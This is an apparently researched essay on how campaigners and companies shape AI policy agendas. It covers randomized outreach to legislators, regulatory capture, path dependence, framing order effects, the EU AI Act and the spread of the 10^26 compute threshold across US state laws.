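Researchers can rule out a common cause by randomly assigning messages to recipients. Schiff and Schiff did this in late 2021 for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), working with an AI think tank that emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

Each office received one of three kinds of email. One told a story, another offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the third, the control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers also framed each kind around either economic and international competition or ethics, which made six versions. One story was about American rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, the Detroit man whom police arrested after a false face recognition match (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are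 just as important*).

All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, registered or attended. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. That difference is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

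This is encouraging for campaigners, who often have good stories and few technical staff. It also complicates the Twitter result, because legislators who received a message about ethics were just as interested as those who received one about competition. But these were state legislators responding to a neutral think tank, and a group that demanded a ban might have met with less interest. The party result may not hold today. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan.

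The percentages are relative, so they don't show how many people responded. If 50 of every 1,000 control emails had led to a click, a 34 percent increase would bring the number to 67, and 933 offices would still not have clicked. The control email also gave readers less to click on, since it had no story or fact sheet about AI. Some of the increase may therefore have occurred only because legislators' offices prefer information about a subject to information about a think tank.

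Many steps also separate a click from a law. Someone in the office has to tell the legislator, who has to decide that the subject deserves a bill, find co-sponsors, get the bill through a committee and, in most states, two chambers, and persuade the governor to sign it. The experiment tested only the first step, the click, and, like the framing studies that Entman cites, showed each office only one frame.

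Adam Zelizer's research came somewhat closer to lawmaking, though it wasn't about AI. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he described briefing about 75 legislators on real bills while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He assigned the information at random and measured how it changed their positions. For AI, the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* describes a study that identified 181 state bills up to 2022 and looked up how individual legislators voted. Researchers could check whether legislators voted differently depending on which email their offices had received, but one email probably has so small an effect on a vote that even 7,300 offices would be too few to detect it.

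### What reached the strategy documents

Schiff's review of 63 federal strategy documents found plenty of ethical language but mostly traditional remedies. It also recorded which events and statistics officials used to show that AI needed attention, and the overwhelming majority were about economic benefits or rivalry with other countries. Federal strategists paid little attention to evidence like *Gender Shades* and the ACLU's test on members of Congress, which came out in the same years as the documents.

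Among ethical concerns, privacy, transparency and trust got a good deal of space, while fairness, inequality and human rights got less. Schiff suggests that officials find it easier to act on problems that engineers seem able to fix, such as some threats to privacy. Inequality has no such fix, and reducing it might conflict with the goal of faster innovation. This explanation matches Kingdon's account of which proposals survive. Schiff also found that officials called for public participation almost everywhere, but their specific recommendations mostly named industry or government experts.

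He presents these explanations as preliminary. Governments are also likely to emphasize growth and security in strategy documents, so these documents may understate what campaigners achieved in hearings or individual agencies.

Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, combined these three lines of research and concluded that the agenda was still "primarily expert-driven". All three used American data from before ChatGPT's release, and the same researcher led or co-wrote them. Far more people have opinions about AI now, so public pressure may work differently.

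### Companies set agendas too

Campaigners compete for officials' attention with companies that have much more money. Industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, according to a count cited in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. The paper examines how companies might achieve "regulatory capture", which it defines as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest.

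Researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of company influence, more than any other channel. An expert at an American think tank said that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting". Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

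The experts described several ways companies influence AI policy. Companies tell officials that regulation would help China win, or that a country must choose between safety and innovation. They run workshops that define which harms matter. They also publish their own safety policies, which officials may then treat as the natural starting point for a law. An AI ethics researcher said that the companies' focus on text and image generation helped keep police, military and surveillance uses out of the discussion. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else.

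Campaigners use some of the same methods. The Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, and Article 36 supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", which diplomats still argue about. Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts show that companies try to set the agenda, but not how often they succeed. The researchers showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

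The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news stories for evidence of company influence. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, ignoring existing laws and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances. The most common argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 stories, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

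The total of 249 depends heavily on which stories Birhane and colleagues chose and how they coded them. They took 25 stories from a collection they had shared among themselves for its relevance to AI regulation, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the British, South Korean and French summits and the AI Act negotiations. They found lobbying in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second. Two people coded each story separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 stories and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which corrected some simple mistakes, but another team might not reach the same total.

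The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also take a side, since they want governments to treat capture as an emergency. Their method has the same weakness as a list of famous open letters, because it records what companies did without comparing it with pressure that failed, such as the technology companies' 2025 campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws. The researchers did not count campaigners' tactics in the same stories, so the results can't show whether companies or campaigners had more influence.

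Some influence never appears in the news or on Twitter. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported in March that Democratic state lawmakers were exchanging bill language and comparing notes on industry lobbying in a private group on the messaging app Signal. Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited money on American elections, were meanwhile spending record amounts against state candidates who supported tougher AI rules. Legislators who drop a bill for fear of that spending are unlikely to say so publicly, and those who copy a clause from the chat may not know whether a campaigner or a company wrote it.

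## Whether the first framing lasts

Campaigners who hurry to act first expect that whoever describes a problem first will influence how governments deal with it long afterwards. A clause that legislators copy from one state's bill into another may indeed stay in force for decades, but a new majority may also repeal it within a year.

An early choice is locked in when it persists because it has become hard to change, even though better choices exist. Survival alone doesn't show lock-in. San Francisco may have kept its face recognition ban because most of its voters still approve of it, and the Pentagon may have kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" because the phrase doesn't constrain anyone. Evidence of lock-in would include a rival option at the start, switching that became harder later and, ideally, people in power who wanted to switch but found it too difficult.

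### Why early choices can be hard to reverse

Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) is the best-known account of how this happens. He used "path dependence" only for processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next more likely because the benefits of staying on it grow relative to those of switching.

His illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red jumps from a half to two thirds. A red draw from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls moves the share only from 50 to 50.5 percent. Because later draws change the mix less, it settles, but nobody can predict where. An early lead helps but isn't decisive, and red still ends up in the minority about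 one time in four even when the first ball is red.

Pierson took four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies, and all four have equivalents in lawmaking. A legal definition can take months of argument to write, so a second legislature saves effort by copying it. Officials and company lawyers learn to work with a rule and would have to start again with a new one. A rule becomes more convenient as more places adopt it. People also tend to back the version they expect to win.

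New York's RAISE Act illustrates the third of Arthur's sources, the convenience of a shared rule. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, but SB 53 became law first. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version replaced much of New York's text with California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the change might make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. New York's earlier passage of a bill may have mattered less than the fact that most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California.

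Laws also create jobs. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act sets up an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law and enforce parts of it. Once that office has staff and a budget, its employees will have a reason to defend the law and perhaps to seek its expansion. Pierson adds that people with authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, which may turn a small early advantage into a large one.

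Early drafts can influence later bargaining too, because negotiators usually amend the existing text rather than start again. The EU's final limits on live face recognition, for example, kept the basic design of the Commission's 2021 proposal, a ban with exceptions. But Parliament wanted no exceptions and national governments insisted on them, so the two sides might have compromised on a similar design whatever the Commission had written.

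Pierson thought politics more prone to lock-in than markets are. Customers leave a company with a bad product, but people who dislike a regulator can't easily switch to another. It is also harder to tell whether a policy is working than whether a product is selling. Politicians bear the burden of a change now, while their successors get the benefits. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" when an adviser raised the future finances of Social Security. Many institutions also require much more than a bare majority to change anything.

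The UN weapons talks therefore look like a case of lock-in, in which the early choice was the venue. In 2013 governments took the subject to a forum that works by consensus, and many now regret the consensus rule but have stayed. The talks don't fit the lock-in explanation perfectly, because the main reason these governments stay, the hope of binding the military powers, was just as strong at the beginning.

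Pierson did not claim that everything in politics works this way. He noted that governments can sometimes move everybody to a new path at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. This was feasible because switching was fairly easy for each person, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together.

### When the latest message wins

Public opinion often does the opposite. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), by the American political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, reports two experiments in which people received competing frames at different times. One was about the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that expanded US surveillance powers. Some participants read arguments about stopping terrorists and then, days later, arguments about civil liberties. Others read them in the reverse order or read both sides together. The second experiment used a proposal to limit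 urban growth and spread the messages over several weeks.

When people read both sides together, the frames largely cancelled out. When time passed between them, most people moved towards the side they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. Similar people could therefore end up for or against the Patriot Act depending on the order in which they read the same two arguments.

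In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman asked one group to judge, as they read, how each statement affected their support for the law. These participants formed an opinion straight away, remembered it, and gave more weight to the earlier message when they later read the opposing one. Other participants were given a task that drew their attention to the style of the statements. They had no settled opinion to defend and followed the latest message.

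A campaigner addressing the general public shortly before a vote should therefore try to speak last. The advice may be different for a campaigner addressing a committee's staff, who have to write an assessment of a bill as soon as it arrives and may have to defend it later. The staff probably resemble the people who judged each statement as they read, but this is an inference, because Chong and Druckman did not test officials.

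A statute can stay on the books after people have forgotten the argument for it, because once it passes, its opponents have to assemble a majority to repeal it. But official policy can also end faster than opinions change. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with one signature, which didn't change the minds of people who had come to worry about AI in the meantime.

### Demands that fit into a law

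The wording of a campaign's demand may affect its chances of survival as much as its timing. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, examined the position papers that companies, charities, academics and others sent to the European Commission in 2020 about its AI white paper. The Commission had dropped the idea of a temporary face recognition ban from that white paper.

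Lake kept 326 of the 440 papers, excluding the rest for their language or lack of content. He wrote rules that sorted sentences into themes such as fundamental rights, innovation, human oversight and the design of regulation. Only about nine percent of sentences contained a belief that the rules could classify. A clustering program then sorted the papers into six groups with similar priorities. The groups cut across the usual divide between industry and civil society. The largest put most emphasis on standards, certification and risk assessment, and contained papers from companies, universities, charities and public authorities.

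He then compared each group's mix of themes with the mix in the 2020 white paper and in the final AI Act of 2024. Between the two documents, the match declined least for the group concerned with technical governance and most for the groups that stressed innovation or the needs of industry, even though firms and business associations made up about 70 percent of the industry group. Papers about rights fell in between. Their concerns tended to last where they were expressed as a prohibition or a duty of human oversight, and to shrink where they remained broad statements about ethics and society.

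A specific demand is easier to write into law than a general principle. Suppose a campaign demands that face recognition respect human dignity. Officials would still have to work out what that requires in practice. If the campaign instead demanded that a judge approve each search in advance, that wording could go into a statute almost unchanged, and the AI Act contains a rule much like it.

Lake's result partly reflects the difference between white papers and laws. A white paper can discuss hopes and problems, but a law has to specify who must do what, so almost any law would look more administrative than the white paper before it. Lake acknowledges this, and says his method shows correspondence but cannot show who influenced the text. His rules may also miss the precise legal phrasing that law firms and business associations favour, so his figures may understate how much industry kept. The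 thesis is good evidence about which kinds of demand end up in legislation, but much weaker evidence that rephrasing a dropped demand would have kept it in.

### The number that outlived its order

Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order has since been revoked, but California and New York laws now use the same threshold.

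A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters and about 16.7 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 10^12 × 16.7 × 10^12, or roughly 10^26 operations. A model with half as many parameters and twice as much text needs the same number. If 25,000 chips each managed 400 trillion operations a second, they would finish in about 116 days. Renting them would cost about $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour per chip.

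| Text | Threshold | Additional test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | A lower limit, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data | Report training and safety tests to the government | Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models on other grounds | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks | In force |
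| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut down | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety plan, incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | 10^26 | A revenue test for the heaviest duties | Published safety plan, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

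*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the think tank LawAI, calls the order's threshold the first "living example" of a compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute had already suggested measuring computation when it called for a pause that spring. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 shows the order's number with a cost test added. The bill would also have covered a model made by adjusting a covered model using another 3 × 10^25 operations. The 2025 draft of SB 53 kept the number without a cost test, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. As signed, SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training and all later adjustments, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

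One weakness of the cost test was that a fall in rental prices could take a training run out of SB 1047's scope. In the example, the same run would cost less than $100 million if the rent fell below about $1.44 an hour. New York's legislature used the same test in its original bill, then replaced it with California's approach.

Europe set its limit at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American 10^26. A trillion-parameter model would reach the European limit after training on only about 1.7 trillion tokens. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, pointed out that the choice of limit determined which companies would have to deal with government agencies. At the time, outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, above the European limit and below the American one. European lawmakers had the American figure available but adopted only its unit of measurement.

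Critics thought any such threshold arbitrary. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quoted the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if 10^26 was "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". Others worry that the number is becoming outdated. LawAI warned California's policy advisers that better algorithms, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and extra computation while a model is in use could make models below the threshold worth regulating. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly two thirds a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European limit.

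California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can change its own without a new act. An early version of SB 1047 would have let a new state body reset that bill's threshold starting in 2027. LawAI noted that the final draft largely lacked ways to update the law, and predicted that later bills would also leave them out unless someone championed them.

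It is unclear whether the figure is locked in. It remained in use after a change of president, a veto and the loss of much of its original rationale, since it no longer sits above every model on the market. Legislators had other measures to choose from, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists test scores, revenue, numbers of users and types of use among them. Three American texts after the order share one round number, most likely because of copying. But nobody seems to have tried hard to change the figure, and a legislature could do so easily. It may have lasted mainly because it still picked out roughly the companies that lawmakers had in mind. California and New York have also made it less important by using revenue to decide which companies bear the heaviest duties.

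A state's definitions will become harder to replace if more governments and companies organise their work around them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### How early choices come undone

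A change of government is the quickest way to undo an early policy choice, but a rule is harder to remove once other jurisdictions have copied it. Trump ended a federal reporting duty when he revoked Biden's order, but the duty's threshold had already been copied into state bills that he could not repeal. His administration can still challenge state laws in court, and Congress could preempt them.

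When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to win the argument again to keep it. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023 because legislators did not renew it. The Pentagon's directive also had an expiry date, but the department wanted to keep the policy and reissued it. Expiry dates seem to matter most when a rule's supporters have lost strength or moved on to other issues.

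Technology can remove the reason for a rule without changing its text. Better face recognition made it easier for Virginia to replace a ban with a test score, and more efficient training is slowly weakening the reason for the 10^26 training compute threshold. Officials can also keep a campaign's word but change its meaning, as Trump did when he made "super intelligence" the government's name for all AI. Because wording is easy to change, it is a poor indicator of whether a framing is locked in.

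Rejected policy options sometimes return. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside AI companies and kill switches. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, and that a new draft of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds recursive self-improvement to its list of catastrophic risks. None of these proposals is law yet, but Newsom asked for stronger remedies a year after signing SB 53, which suggests that the law did not lock in disclosure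 as California's remedy.

### The cases compared

The table scores each campaign on how far governments were still following its demands in early December 2026. "Kept" means that an official text or body still largely matches the campaign's version, and "partly" means that some of the text or body does. "Lost" means that a government adopted the campaign's version and later dropped it. A dash means that a new institution was not among the campaign's main demands.

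Several scores depend on judgement. The 2023 pause letter, for example, called for regulators, but Britain and the United States created institutes that can test models and cannot block them. Its score for institutions is therefore "partly", even though both institutes still exist. The scores also don't measure how much credit campaigners deserve. San Francisco's ban gets the highest marks, although the city's voters may have done more to preserve it than campaigners did in 2019.

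| Case | Words | Problem definition | Instrument | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer robots report and Pentagon directive, 2012 | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted | – |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Partly | Partly | Not adopted | Kept |
| San Francisco's face recognition ban, 2019 | Kept | Kept | Kept | – |
| Face recognition bans in New Orleans and Virginia, 2020 and 2021 | Partly | Partly | Lost | – |
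| EU limits on face recognition, since 2021 | Partly | Kept | Partly | – |
| Open letters and Bletchley summit, 2023 | Partly | Partly | Not adopted | Partly |
| State laws on frontier AI, since 2024 | Kept | Kept | Partly | Partly |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Meaning reversed | Not adopted | Not adopted | – |
| Warnings from AI company staff, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Not adopted | – |
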